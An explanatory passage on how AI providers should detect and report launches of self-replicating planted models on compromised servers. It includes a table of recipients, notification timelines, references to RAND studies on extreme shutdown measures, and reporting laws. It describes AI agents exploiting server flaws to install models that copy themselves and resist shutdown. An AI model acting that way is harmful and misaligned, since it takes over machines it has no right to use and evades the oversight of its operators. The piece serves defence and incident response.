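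*The Closing Window* (2026) is similarly pessimistic about a catastrophically dangerous model that could copy itself and resist shutdown. It cites a RAND study of extreme measures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics and attempts to shut down the global internet. Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

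On current evidence, measures like these would do far more harm than the planted models. Cloud companies and server owners can use ordinary methods to deal with replicas that need data-center processors and servers with easily exploited flaws. The extreme proposals matter mainly as a reason to act early, while there are still few enough machines for people to clean them one by one.

### What the provider should tell them, and how fast

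Each recipient needs different information, and most of it should already be in the launcher's transcript.

| Recipient | What the provider should send | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | Its address, the time, how the agent got in and which model it installed | Disconnect the machine, fix the flaw, change passwords and look for further copies |
| Cloud company | The machine's address and the time of the launch | Find the customer, suspend the machine and check others for the same activity |
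| Model library | The machine's address, the model's name and the time of the download | Look for related downloads |
| Other AI providers | The planted model's instructions and any linked addresses | Search their own traffic for the same text |
| Authorities | A summary of the launch and a list of affected machines | Reach owners the provider can't find and coordinate across borders |

In its warning, the provider should tell the machine's owner whether the planted model has instructions to copy itself, because that determines how urgent the problem is. The owner should save the harness and instructions before wiping the machine, and send them to the provider. These files may list further targets, or show that the model came from an earlier planted model rather than directly from the launcher. The provider can usually leave the rest of the customer's transcript out of the warning, which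 would protect the customer if the account was stolen.

A provider should aim to warn the owner and the cloud company within an hour of confirming a launch. The owner then has to find and remove the model, ideally within the 3 to 12 hours that would keep a population from growing even where suitable targets are plentiful. In July, Anthropic notified the affected organizations three days after it identified the incidents. Nothing was spreading then, but at one attempt an hour, a planted model could have made about 6 to 24 copies in three days.

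Finding the right person to warn may take longer than writing the warning. When Anthropic published its account on July 30, it was still trying to reach the third organization. A transcript may contain only an IP address, which doesn't identify the owner. The cloud company that controls the address can identify its customer, so the provider should contact that company at the same time as it tries to reach the owner. The provider should also arrange an emergency contact at each large cloud company in advance.

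A person should confirm the alarm before the provider asks anyone to suspend a machine. In the illustration above, about 100 of the 108 sessions that remained after two checks were innocent, and suspending the wrong server could shut down a hospital's software. Asking an owner to inspect a particular machine does much less harm if the alarm is false, so the provider can do so on weaker evidence.

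The law gives providers only a limited incentive to act this fast. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. The Next Web points out that such duties begin only once a company knows about an incident. They therefore give companies no direct reason to search for incidents. A rule like the one OpenAI proposes might also miss a launch that a customer ordered, since the model could carry it out without circumventing any of its provider's controls. A launch rule would have to cover both cases and require notice to the owners of affected machines as well as to the government.
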